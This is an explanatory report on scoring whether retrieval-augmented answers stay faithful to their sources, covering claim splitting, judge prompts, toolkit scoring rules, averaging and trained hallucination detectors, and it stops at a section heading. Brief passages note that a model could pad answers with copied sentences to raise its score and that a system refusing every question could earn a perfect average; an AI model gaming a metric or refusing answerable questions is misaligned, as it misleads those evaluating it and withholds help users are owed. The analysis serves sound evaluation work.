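# Faithfulness of retrieval-augmented answers to their sources: how it is scored, and whether refusals and fixed fallback answers reduce hallucination

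## What faithfulness to sources means and how answers lose it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT search and many company help assistants work this way. Faithfulness, also called groundedness, is the degree to which the documents given to the model support the answer.

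The name "retrieval-augmented generation" dates from May 2020, when Patrick Lewis and eleven co-authors paired a text generator with a searchable index of Wikipedia. According to *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation* (Rijo, 2026), they wanted to make a model's knowledge easier to update and to show where an answer came from. The second aim fails when an answer departs from the retrieved documents, as often happens.

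### From documents to an answer

In the pipeline Rijo describes, software prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. It cuts them into passages, or chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. A database stores the vectors with the text.

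When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the database returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. Many systems also run a keyword search, because search by meaning can miss exact strings such as product codes. A reranker, another model that scores each passage against the question, then trims the list. The software puts the remaining passages into the prompt, the text the language model works from, with an instruction to answer from them. Adding passages to the prompt doesn't change the language model itself, which still has everything it learned in training when it writes the answer.

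Take an invented airline that runs such a system. A passenger whose flight was cancelled asks how refunds work, and the search returns this passage:

> Passengers whose flight is cancelled may request a refund within 90 days. Most refunds are paid within two weeks. Vouchers cannot be refunded.

From it the model writes:

> You can request a refund within 90 days. It will be paid within two weeks. Vouchers cannot be refunded. Refunds go to your original card.

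The sentences about the 90 days and the vouchers match the passage. "It will be paid within two weeks" turns what usually happens into a promise. The sentence about the original card has no basis in the passage, but few readers would question it because it sounds like the way refunds normally work.

### Faithful, correct and relevant

An answer is correct if it is true, whatever the documents say, and relevant if it addresses the question. An answer can be faithful, correct or relevant without being either of the other two.

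Suppose the passenger asks only how long she has to request a refund. "Vouchers cannot be refunded" is faithful to the passage but does not answer her question. It would also be false if the airline had changed its voucher rule last week without updating the page. "Refunds go to your original card" may well be correct, but it is not in the passage and does not answer her question. "You have 30 days" is relevant but false and unsupported by the passage.

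Real systems produce such mixtures. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) asked their system for the facts of one defendant's crimes. It replied that she had received a life sentence for homicide, which was true and in the documents, but left out that she had tampered with a business partner's brakes. An honest reply that the documents do not contain the answer can also fall short. *OrbitAI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026), a test of a workplace assistant, treats such a reply as faithful but incorrect when the question did have an answer.

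Researchers disagree about whether models may add true information that is not in the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, were willing to accept such additions in news summaries, but found that over 90% of the material models added from outside the article was wrong. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, a large collection of model answers with the unsupported words marked by hand, count a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards as a hallucination if the source doesn't mention it, even if it is true. They do so because models often get such details wrong, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that this labels true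 statements as errors, and that catching false claims matters more than catching unsupported ones.

The strict view seems right for the airline, because its refund page sets the rule and the model can't learn from other sources where this airline sends refunds. A general-knowledge assistant has less reason to be so strict. In this report, "hallucination" means a statement that the supplied documents do not support, whether or not it is true.

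### Contradicting the source and adding to it

An unfaithful statement may conflict with the documents or go beyond them. Maynez and colleagues made an early version of this distinction, calling a hallucination "intrinsic" when the model misused material from the document and "extrinsic" when it brought in material from outside. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. The error was intrinsic because the article mentioned Khan and the office of mayor but did not say that he had held it.

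Later usage is narrower. In the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), "intrinsic" means that the output contradicts the source, and "extrinsic" means that the output cannot be verified from the source. If an article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary's claim that the regulator rejected it is an intrinsic hallucination, and a remark about Chinese trials of a Covid vaccine, which the article never mentions, is an extrinsic one.

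*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses plainer labels for each claim, or single factual statement, in an answer. A claim is entailed if it must be true whenever the documents are true. Otherwise it is contradicted or baseless, and one such claim is enough to mark the whole answer as unfaithful. In the paper's example, a policy offers a free trial only to new users. The claim that the policy applies to all users is contradicted, while a promise of priority email support is baseless because the policy doesn't mention it.

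The original-card sentence is baseless by these labels. "It will be paid within two weeks" is harder to classify. It is compatible with the passage, since this passenger's refund may be one of the quick ones, but claims more than the passage supports. Niu and colleagues have one category for subtle conflicts, where a change of terms alters the meaning, and another for subtle additions, where the answer extends the text by inference. Two careful readers could choose different categories, but neither would call the sentence faithful.

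In answers to questions, additions are much more common than contradictions. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports 28,986 characters of additions and 2,349 of contradictions in RAGTruth's question-answering data, a ratio of about twelve to one. For summaries the ratio is nearer two to one. Additions take more work to check, because someone has to read the whole source to confirm that nothing supports them, whereas a contradiction can be compared with the sentence it conflicts with.

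How often answers contain either kind depends heavily on the model. Niu and colleagues marked at least one hallucination in 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers to questions, and in 510 of the 989 from Llama-2-7B, a small open model. Both models date from 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The rates are probably also too low. Yu and colleagues report that when other annotators rechecked 408 of the RAGTruth examples, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

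### Where answers lose their footing

An answer can fail before the model starts writing. Leung and colleagues asked their system what platform a holiday company had introduced in April 2019. The software had split the document just after the sentence naming an online booking platform, and the model received only the text that followed. It replied that the platform was not specified, which was faithful to that text but useless to the reader.

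Missing evidence becomes a faithfulness problem when the model answers anyway. When the same system was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, it had passages about that year but none about fundraising, and it stated that the company had raised nothing. When asked where a retailer's shares were traded, it named the New York Stock Exchange, apparently because some irrelevant passages mentioned New York. It therefore matters a good deal whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question, a condition known as sufficient context.

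Much of what models add to fill such gaps comes from their training. When asked for a company's total liabilities, which the documents did not give, the system added up acquisitions and financing and answered $85 million. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Faithfulness-QA* that models also frequently fall back on their training when the passage contains the answer. They took two standard question sets and replaced the answer names in the passages with other names of the same type, which produced 99,094 cases where the passage conflicts with what a model may have memorised. A model that still gives the original name has not used the passage. The original card in the refund answer is most easily explained the same way, since refunds usually go back to the card used to pay.

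A model can also misread its sources. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) notes that a model may ignore, distort or overgeneralize from the evidence it is given. In one RAGTruth example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30, but the answer gives weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures".

Leung and colleagues tried to count these failures. Their automatic classifier sorted 832 wrong answers to questions on finance, law and medicine by the stage at fault:

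| Stage at fault | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Cutting documents into passages | 239 |
| Retrieval | 262 |
| Reranking | 59 |
| Writing the answer | 272 |

Misreading made up 178 of the 272 writing errors, invented content 34, and reliance on training only 4, but training would hardly have covered the particular companies and court cases in the questions. These counts are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators about the stage only 57.8% of the time and assigned errors to the writing stage more often than they did. They also cover wrong answers, some of which were faithful to their sources. Better cutting and wider retrieval reduced total errors from 832 to 534, but errors in the writing stage rose from 272 to 288.

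A change in the strength of a statement is the easiest loss to overlook. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The most common change was from a quantified statement to an unquantified one, which is close to what happened to "most" in the refund answer. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies did not help and, if anything, made broad conclusions more likely.

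Rewording can also change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from science and radiology. On average, between 30% and 49% of the rewrites changed how certain the statement sounded, depending on the model, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the certainty than to lower it. One radiology report offered lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. Both studies concern summaries and rewrites, so their rates may not apply to question answering, but a RAG system also restates passages in new words and can distort them in the same ways.

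### Why temperature zero does not fix the text

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next token. The evidence is mixed on whether setting it to zero preserves the strength of a statement. Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions 76% less likely at temperature zero than at 0.7, whereas Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most likely token made distortions of certainty worse. They measured different things in different models, so neither result refutes the other, but it would be unwise to rely on the setting.

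Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee the same words each time. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

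The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects that order. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the number of other requests can change which one the model picks. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a separate speed test the fixed order raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

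The software and hardware used to run a model can also change its output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, swapped only the code that computes the model's attention step, and the text changed on 39% to 55% of mathematics prompts across three model families. Repeat runs of one of those models without the swap differed less than 1% of the time. Such differences can change the final answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a standard deviation of up to 9% in one model's accuracy on a mathematics test across different hardware and batch sizes.

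Even if the model promised payment within two weeks in identical words every time, the refund answer would still be unfaithful to its source. "Deterministic" here means that a rule fixes the text and no model writes it, which is a stronger requirement than identical output. Examples include stock refusals, word-for-word quotations, filled-in templates and answers that staff approved beforehand.

### Judging a check

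For a check that looks for unfaithful answers, precision is the share of flagged answers that are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful answers that it flags. Yu and colleagues ran a commercial scorer from the company Vectara on 408 answers and measured a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.269. Every answer it flagged was unfaithful, but it missed nearly three in four of the unfaithful answers. A single recall figure can also hide poor performance on one type of error. The method in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* had a recall of about 76% on evident additions and 16% on evident conflicts.

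Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges, human or machine, agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The correction matters most when nearly all answers are fine, because two judges who approve nearly everything without checking will still agree almost always. The two annotators of each RAGTruth response agreed 91.8% of the time, before correcting for chance. If both flagged responses at the collection's overall rate of 43.1%, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.83.

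### Three ways to respond

One response to unfaithful answers is to score them and hold back or repair those that score badly. Scoring typically means splitting each answer into claims and counting how many the documents support. In the refund example, a good scorer would flag the claim that the money goes to the original card, and perhaps the promise that it arrives within two weeks. Another response is to refuse when support is lacking, so a passenger who asks where her money will go is told that the page doesn't include that information. The third is to show her text the model did not write, such as the airline's own sentence, which includes the word "most" that the answer dropped.

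## The case for scoring answers claim by claim

If the airline in the refund example had staff compare every answer with the refund page, the work would be slow and they would still miss errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, re-examined summaries that human annotators had passed as faithful but in which five language models had all flagged at least one sentence. A reviewer compared a sample of the flagged sentences with the source documents and confirmed 61 of 78 as errors. These were the most suspicious cases, so the figure isn't an error rate for human readers. It does fit the paper's explanation that strict checking means breaking a long text into parts and verifying each one, and that overloaded readers settle for a general impression instead.

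People who build RAG systems usually have no reference answers, meaning correct answers that a person wrote in advance, to compare the system's answers with, as Es, James and colleagues pointed out in *Ragas* (2023). But they always have the retrieved text. A judge, meaning a general language model prompted to decide whether the documents support a claim, can use that text to score any answer, including answers to questions nobody foresaw. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a company that makes monitoring software for such systems, suggests scoring 5 to 10 percent of live traffic to see the trend.

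Langfuse argues that a judge's ratings of whole answers drift between runs and that nobody can define what separates a 3 from a 4. It is easier for the judge to answer a yes-or-no question about a single claim, such as whether the passage says that refunds go to the original card. The list of failed claims also shows a developer which sentence to fix. The developer can then tell whether the error came from the model or the search by checking if the passage contained the right fact.

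Faithfulness can be scored without reference answers, but the score then doesn't measure whether an answer is true. Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, tested five models on 200 questions about telecoms documents. The model with the highest faithfulness, 0.859, scored only 0.303 for factual agreement with the experts' reference answers. Another model scored lower on faithfulness (0.780) but higher on agreement (0.380). The search returned the right passage in its top three results for only 28.5% of the questions, so a model could follow the retrieved text closely and still be wrong.

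### Split, check, divide

The method Es and colleagues proposed has three steps. A language model first turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. A judge then reads the retrieved text and the statements, explains its view of each, and gives a verdict of yes or no. The score is

*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|

where |*S*| is the number of statements and |*V*| the number that the judge found the text to support. The refund answer yields four statements. The passage supports those about the 90 days and the vouchers but not those about the two weeks and the original card, so *F* = 2/4 = 0.50.

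Es and colleagues tested the score against human choices. They took 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022 and had ChatGPT write a question about each. ChatGPT then answered every question twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Two annotators picked the more faithful answer in each pair and agreed about 95% of the time. The claim-by-claim score was higher for the annotators' choice in 95% of pairs. Asking the same model to rate each answer from 0 to 10 matched their choice in 72% of pairs, and asking it which answer was more faithful matched in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

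The gap between the methods supports splitting answers into claims, because all three were tested on the same pairs. The 95% figure deserves less weight. With 50 pairs, it amounts to two or three wrong choices, and the pairs were easy. The losing answers came from a model writing, without the page, about events later than its training. Those answers are much easier to spot than one that has dropped the word "most".

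Ties also complicate such comparisons, because an answer with two claims can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, so two answers of different quality often get the same score. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), which reuses the 50 pairs, therefore includes a worst-case figure that counts a pair as correct only when the better answer scores strictly higher.

The formula is now widely used. Ragas, the toolkit that grew out of the paper, still gives it in its current documentation, *Faithfulness*. Ragas also allows a small model trained to detect unsupported text to replace the judge. The toolkit Haystack scores answers with the same formula, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the measure.

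### What can go wrong in the split

Because the formula counts claims, the score depends on what is treated as a single claim. *CREDENCE* (2026), a framework for splitting sentences into claims, sets four requirements: each claim should contain at most one independently checkable assertion, the claims together should cover the sentence, they should keep every person or thing it names, and no two should have nearly the same meaning. Whether a model meets all four depends partly on how its instructions are worded. When earlier frameworks gave different models different splitting prompts, the prompts alone caused a gap of up to 0.14 on one of the paper's measures.

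The first two requirements conflict when a sentence carries conditions. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) runs two existing tools on the same text, which says that France is in Europe and, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. RefChecker extracts four claims, treating the year and the exclusion as separate claims. VeriScore extracts two and keeps both conditions attached to the population figure. If the source gave that figure for 2025 instead, one claim in each set would be wrong, so the same mistake would produce a score of 0.75 with RefChecker and 0.50 with VeriScore.

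Small and large claims both have drawbacks. Small claims lose context. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" is hard to check without a year. A large claim can be marked wrong because of one detail, even if the rest is correct. It can also be wrongly accepted. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that statements with several parts, when left whole, sometimes passed because the evidence supported one of the parts.

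TriQua addresses this by keeping the conditions attached to the core statement while the judge reads it, then counting the core and each condition separately. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, a small improvement over RefChecker (0.085) and VeriScore (0.090) when all three used the same large model. The choice of splitter seems to matter little over a long biography with dozens of claims, but it can decide whether a refund answer with four claims passes.

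Pronouns cause a different problem. The claim "It will be paid within two weeks" is unclear once it is separated from the refund answer, because "it" could refer to something else. If the retrieved text also promised compensation for delays within two weeks, a judge could match the claim to the wrong sentence and approve it. Newer splitting prompts therefore include an instruction to replace pronouns with the names they stand for, and some tools add a separate step for this. This works fairly well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text.

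Some sentences shouldn't be treated as claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that counting examples and hypothetical cases as claims can penalise a model unfairly. Langfuse would also exclude hedges, questions to the user, and admissions such as "I could not find this in the documentation". Marking such an admission as unsupported would penalise the model for being honest.

An answer that only declines has no claims to score. In an example prompt from Ragas, the reply "Sorry, I can't provide an answer to that question" produces an empty list of claims, so the faithfulness formula would divide zero by zero. Developers therefore have to choose a score for such answers. Langfuse's sample code gives them 1.0, so a system that refused every question would have a perfect average.

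### How much inference counts as support

Almost no answer repeats its source word for word, so a judge has to accept some inference. Ragas illustrates its metric with a source that calls Einstein "a German-born theoretical physicist", born on 14 March 1879, and an answer that says he was born in Germany on 20 March. The answer scores 0.5 because the source supports the country but not the date. Accepting the country requires reading "German-born" as "born in Germany", an inference few people would object to.

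In another example from the same documentation, an answer scores 1.0 for saying that the first Super Bowl took place on January 15, 1967. The source gives that date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never mentions the Super Bowl. The answer is true, but part of its support, the fact that these were the same game, came from the judge's training.

Langfuse's prompt is meant to prevent this. A claim passes only if the text "states or directly implies it", and outside knowledge doesn't count even when the claim is true. According to the guide, judges otherwise tend to approve whatever they know to be true. This tendency would be a serious problem for the airline, because a judge would probably believe the sentence about the original card.

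Scoring that allows too little inference is also a problem. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) used Ragas to score a system that answers questions about AI laws in 68 jurisdictions. A comparison of the British and Canadian approaches scored 0.8, partly because it described each approach in general terms that went slightly beyond the documents. But the user had asked for a comparison, which requires characterising both approaches.

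Ford and colleagues' other example is less clear. An accurate answer about Article 17 of the EU's data protection law, the right to erasure, scored only 0.5 when the search had returned sentence fragments. They think the metric penalised sound legal interpretation. The score may equally be correct, because if the fragments didn't contain the conditions the answer listed, the model supplied them from memory.

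Some claims also need two passages. Suppose another page on the airline's site says that a delay of more than five hours counts as a cancellation. "You can request a refund for a six-hour delay" then follows only from the two pages together. Es and colleagues' prompt shows the judge all the retrieved text at once, so the judge can combine the pages, though it may fail to. Other prompts make this harder. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from simulated workplace emails in which the evidence for an answer is often scattered over several messages. Yet its faithfulness prompt has the judge name a single piece of evidence for each claim, so the judge can't properly record the evidence for a claim that rests on two emails.

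### One answer, three scores

The prompt in WINSYN also replaces the yes-or-no verdict with three grades. A supported claim gets one point, and a claim gets half a point if the text contains related evidence but doesn't fully confirm it. One advantage is that a judge no longer has to give the same score to "within two weeks", which the passage nearly supports, and the original card, which it doesn't mention. Half credit also makes the score depend less on how the answer is split. A strict judge would give the undivided Einstein sentence 0, while half credit would give it 0.5, the same as Ragas.

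DeepEval, another widely used toolkit, has a much more lenient rule. According to its documentation page, *Faithfulness*, a claim counts as truthful if it does not contradict the retrieved text. Claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts therefore pass, unless the developer switches on a setting that penalises them.

The refund answer scores as follows, if the judge makes no mistakes:

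| Claim | Strict support | Half credit | Contradictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request within 90 days | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment within two weeks | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No refunds for vouchers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Money goes to the original card | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | **2/4 = 0.50** | **2.5/4 = 0.625** | **4/4 = 1.00** |

The score in the middle column could be even higher, because under the WINSYN prompt the judge must also count common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported. This keeps an answer from losing marks for mentioning that Paris is in France. But if the judge also treated "refunds go back to the original card" as common knowledge, the score would rise to 3.5/4 = 0.875.

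Counting only contradictions may suit a general assistant, but it defeats the purpose for the airline because it misses additions, which are far more common than contradictions in answers to questions. *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, a blog post by the developer eyanpen, describes an extreme case. A system gave a detailed technical answer about mobile networks although its search had returned only tables of contents. The judge found the text irrelevant to all 20 claims in the answer, and the score was 1.00. With the stricter setting, it would have been 0.00. This is one developer's account, but the result follows directly from the documented rule.

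A user could easily miss this, because the descriptions of the metric conflict. The FAQ at the bottom of DeepEval's page states that a true claim missing from the retrieved text still counts as unfaithful, which contradicts the default rule given earlier on the page. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, describes the metric elsewhere as counting the claims that the text supports. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, the documentation of a version for another programming language, is more explicit that the metric counts both the claims the text supports and those the judge could not verify.

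The rule can even change within one tool. DeepEval has an optional mode in which a separate model, Jev, answers three questions about the whole answer: whether the text supports every claim, whether no claim contradicts it, and how much of the answer the text supports. The first question counts twice as much as each of the others. If Jev answered no, yes and one half for the refund answer, the score would be (2 × 0 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. Ragas encourages developers to rewrite the judge's instructions. Its *Modifying prompts in metrics* compares prompts to tunable settings and includes a sample instruction, written for a related metric, to accept only what the text directly states. Tuning is sensible, but two teams that both report "Ragas faithfulness" may have applied different rules.

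Other tools use the name for a single grade of the whole answer rather than a share of claims. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* has the judge choose one of five grades, from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes". DataRobot gives 1.0 to an answer that the text fully supports and 0.0 to any other, so the refund answer would get 0.0. DeepEval also has an all-or-nothing mode, called strict, but the refund answer would still get 1 under the default rule because it contains no contradiction.

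The choice of scoring rule matters most when a system acts on a threshold, treating answers that score below it as unfaithful. DeepEval's default threshold is 0.5, and the refund answer reaches it under every rule in the table. At 0.7, the value in DeepEval's code example, the answer fails under strict support and half credit but passes with a full score when only contradictions count against it. A reported faithfulness of 0.9 is therefore uninformative unless the reader knows which claims earn points.

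### What an average hides

Developers usually run a few hundred questions and report the mean score, but very different systems can have the same mean. For example, two systems might each give 100 answers of ten claims. The first makes one unsupported claim in every answer. The second gives 90 answers in which every claim is supported and ten in which every claim is unsupported. Both have a mean faithfulness of 0.9.

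Every user of the first system would read something its sources don't support. With the second, nine users in ten would get a fully supported answer and the tenth would get one that is entirely unsupported. The remedies also differ. Rejecting answers that score below 0.8 would stop all ten bad answers from the second system but none from the first, whose answers all score 0.9. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. If one claim in ten were unsupported and the errors fell at random, about 35 of the 100 answers would have no errors, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35.

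Ford and colleagues report a mean of 0.87 over 49 answers. The four answers they describe in detail scored 1.0, 0.86, 0.8 and 0.5, which gives some idea of the spread. But readers can't tell from the mean how many of the 49 contained an unsupported claim. A lawyer who reads one answer at a time would find that count more useful than the mean.

There are also two ways to take the mean. Langfuse's code averages the scores of the answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Pooling all the claims first gives long answers more weight. For example, if the refund answer has two of its four claims supported and a longer answer has all 16 supported, the average by answer is (0.50 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.75, while the average by claim is 18/20 = 0.90. The average by answer is closer to what a typical user sees, and the average by claim is closer to how much of the system's total output is supported.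 Either is defensible if the report says which it uses.

Averaging also hides differences between claims within a single answer, because every claim has the same weight, however much depends on it. "Vouchers cannot be refunded" has nothing to do with how long the passenger has to request her refund, but it earns a point, and without it the answer's score would drop from 2/4 to 1/3. A model could therefore raise its score by padding its answers with sentences copied from the page.

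The alternative to averaging claim scores is to score the whole answer by its worst claim. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a three-sentence summary with one wrong sentence has a mean score of 0.67 and a minimum of 0. Most research on faithful summaries defines faithfulness by the minimum, but people don't seem to judge that way. Zhang and colleagues had five models score every sentence in four collections of summaries, then compared the mean and minimum scores with human annotators' verdicts on whole summaries. The human verdicts followed the mean more closely than the minimum for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. A scorer that averages may therefore agree better with human verdicts than one that uses the minimum, without being better at finding errors.

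Taking the minimum, however, magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one sound claim in twenty. A flawless answer of ten claims would average about 0.95, but it would fail an all-or-nothing test 40% of the time. The best of the five models in that study disagreed with a human reader on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. Anyone who wants to stop every answer that contains an unsupported claim needs a more accurate judge or must accept losing many good answers.

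## The case for trained detectors, and how current models rank

Scoring a sample of answers afterwards is enough to see how a system is doing, but to stop a bad answer before the passenger reads it, the airline has to check every answer while she waits. That is the main reason some developers prefer a detector, a small model trained to spot unsupported text, to a judge. *Token-Level Truth*, a post from the team behind vLLM, a popular program for running language models, estimates that checking an answer with GPT-4 takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents, or $10,000 to $30,000 a month for a million answers. vLLM's detector, HaluGate, typically adds 76 milliseconds and needs no graphics processor.

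These figures somewhat overstate the detector's advantage. GPT-4 was an expensive judge, and vLLM says a judge running on the developer's own hardware takes half a second to two seconds. HaluGate also slows down with longer documents, taking about 125 milliseconds to find the unsupported words with 4,000 tokens of documents and 365 milliseconds with 16,000. Even the longer time is short compared with the five to thirty seconds that vLLM allows for writing an answer.

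Detectors also give more repeatable results. A judge writes text, so when two tokens are almost equally likely, it may choose a different one on a rerun, which can change its explanation and then its verdict. A detector only calculates a score, and rounding differences affect its verdict only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold. The developer can also keep the same version of a detector for years, whereas a company that hosts a judge model may replace it between monthly evaluations.

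vLLM has other complaints about judges: they favour long answers, answers in their own style and answers in certain positions. Position matters only when a judge compares several answers, which claim-by-claim scoring doesn't ask it to do. vLLM also calls judges hard to interpret, but the judge in the Ragas method explains its view of every claim, while many detectors return only a number.

### From entailment to one score for an answer

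Many detectors build on entailment models, which estimate whether one text, the hypothesis, must be true if another, the premise, is true. To check an answer, a developer supplies the source as the premise and a claim from the answer as the hypothesis.

Many entailment models accept only short texts, so a common method compares the claim with each passage separately and keeps the best result:

*s*(*c*) = max over *i* of *e*(*pᵢ*, *c*)

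where *e*(*pᵢ*, *c*) is the model's score for passage *pᵢ* and claim *c*. The maximum makes more sense than the average because most passages have nothing to do with any particular claim. Suppose the three sentences on the airline's page score 0.95, 0.02 and 0.01 for the claim about the 90 days. The maximum, 0.95, passes the claim, while the average, 0.33, would probably reject it. For the claim about the original card, the scores might be 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02, and the maximum of 0.05 would stop it.

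This method fails when a claim depends on two passages together, as the refund for a six-hour delay did, because neither passage entails the claim alone. It also accepts more unsupported claims as the search returns more passages. If the model has a 1% chance of wrongly judging that a passage supports a claim, and its errors are independent, an unsupported claim checked against twenty passages has an 18% chance of being accepted.

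Vectara's detector HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, compares the whole source with the whole answer and returns one score between 0 and 1. According to Vectara's page *hallucination evaluation model*, the company built the first version by training an existing Microsoft language model on entailment data and then on pairs of texts labelled for factual consistency. These included FEVER, which matches claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but sometimes different meanings. The first version accepted at most 512 tokens for the source and answer together, which is too short for many RAG prompts.

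The open version from 2024, HHEM-2.1-Open, removed this limit. According to a later page for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, it needs less than 600 megabytes of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to check 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor. The page lists scores for some short examples:

| Source | Text to check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Berlin. | The capital of France is Paris. | 0.011 |
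| I am in California | I am in United States. | 0.647 |
| I am in United States | I am in California. | 0.129 |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny. | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg. | 0.054 |

The low score for Paris is right for a measure of faithfulness, because the statement is true but contradicts the source. The California pair's score of only 0.647 is odder, because anyone in California is in the United States. In another example from Vectara, the source describes a rider whose horse leaps a wrecked plane, and the text to check adds that the rider is outdoors, which the source doesn't mention. That pair scores 0.897. Vectara treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination, so the California and rider pairs both pass. A developer who raised the threshold to 0.7 would reject the California pair but keep the rider pair, even though the California inference is safer.

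On questions and answers from RAGTruth, Vectara measured 54% recall and 67% precision for this model, compared with 57% recall and 59% precision for a 2023 version of GPT-4. A model that fits on a laptop roughly matched a large judge, though the judges available now are much stronger.

MiniCheck, which Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett released in 2024, checks whether a document supports an answer, one sentence or claim at a time. Much of its training data is synthetic. GPT-4 wrote claims that combined several facts, along with documents that supported all of them or left one out. This training targets a weakness of some judges, which accept a claim with several parts because the evidence supports one of them.

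### Marking the words at fault

If a detector marks the exact words at fault, a developer can highlight or remove them. The group KRLabs trained LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's hand-marked answers to classify every token of an answer as supported or unsupported. HaluGate follows the same design. Its detector takes the documents, the question and the answer as input, and labels only the answer's tokens. HaluGate then discards labels with a confidence below 0.8 and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases.

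In vLLM's example, a model looks up the Eiffel Tower and receives a record with the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres. It answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate marks "1950" and "500 meters" but not the correct location, Paris.

HaluGate has two other parts. Before the detector runs, a classifier checks whether the prompt calls for facts, so that a request for a poem doesn't trigger warnings about unsupported claims. vLLM trained the classifier on 50,000 examples from 14 datasets to separate factual questions from creative writing, code and opinions. It was right on 96.4% of held-out examples. After the detector runs, an entailment model compares each marked phrase with the documents and labels it as contradicted, unsupported or supported. HaluGate drops the supported phrases as false alarms.

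According to vLLM, the word-level detector alone misses nearly half of all hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are false alarms. The entailment model can remove false alarms but can't recover missed errors, because it receives only the phrases the detector marked. The post gives no accuracy figure for the complete system. vLLM also tried a single model to both find and classify errors, but it did far worse than the word-level detector.

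LettuceDetect also has low recall. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page that collects published results, lists its recall as 0.233 and its precision as 0.921. Vectara's scorer had a recall of 0.269 on the same 408 answers.

Omissions are hard for any word-level method to mark. "It will be paid within two weeks" is unfaithful because it leaves out "most", and a detector can't mark a word that isn't there. It could mark "will" instead, but a developer who saw only that word highlighted might not guess what was wrong.

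### Tying each claim to its evidence

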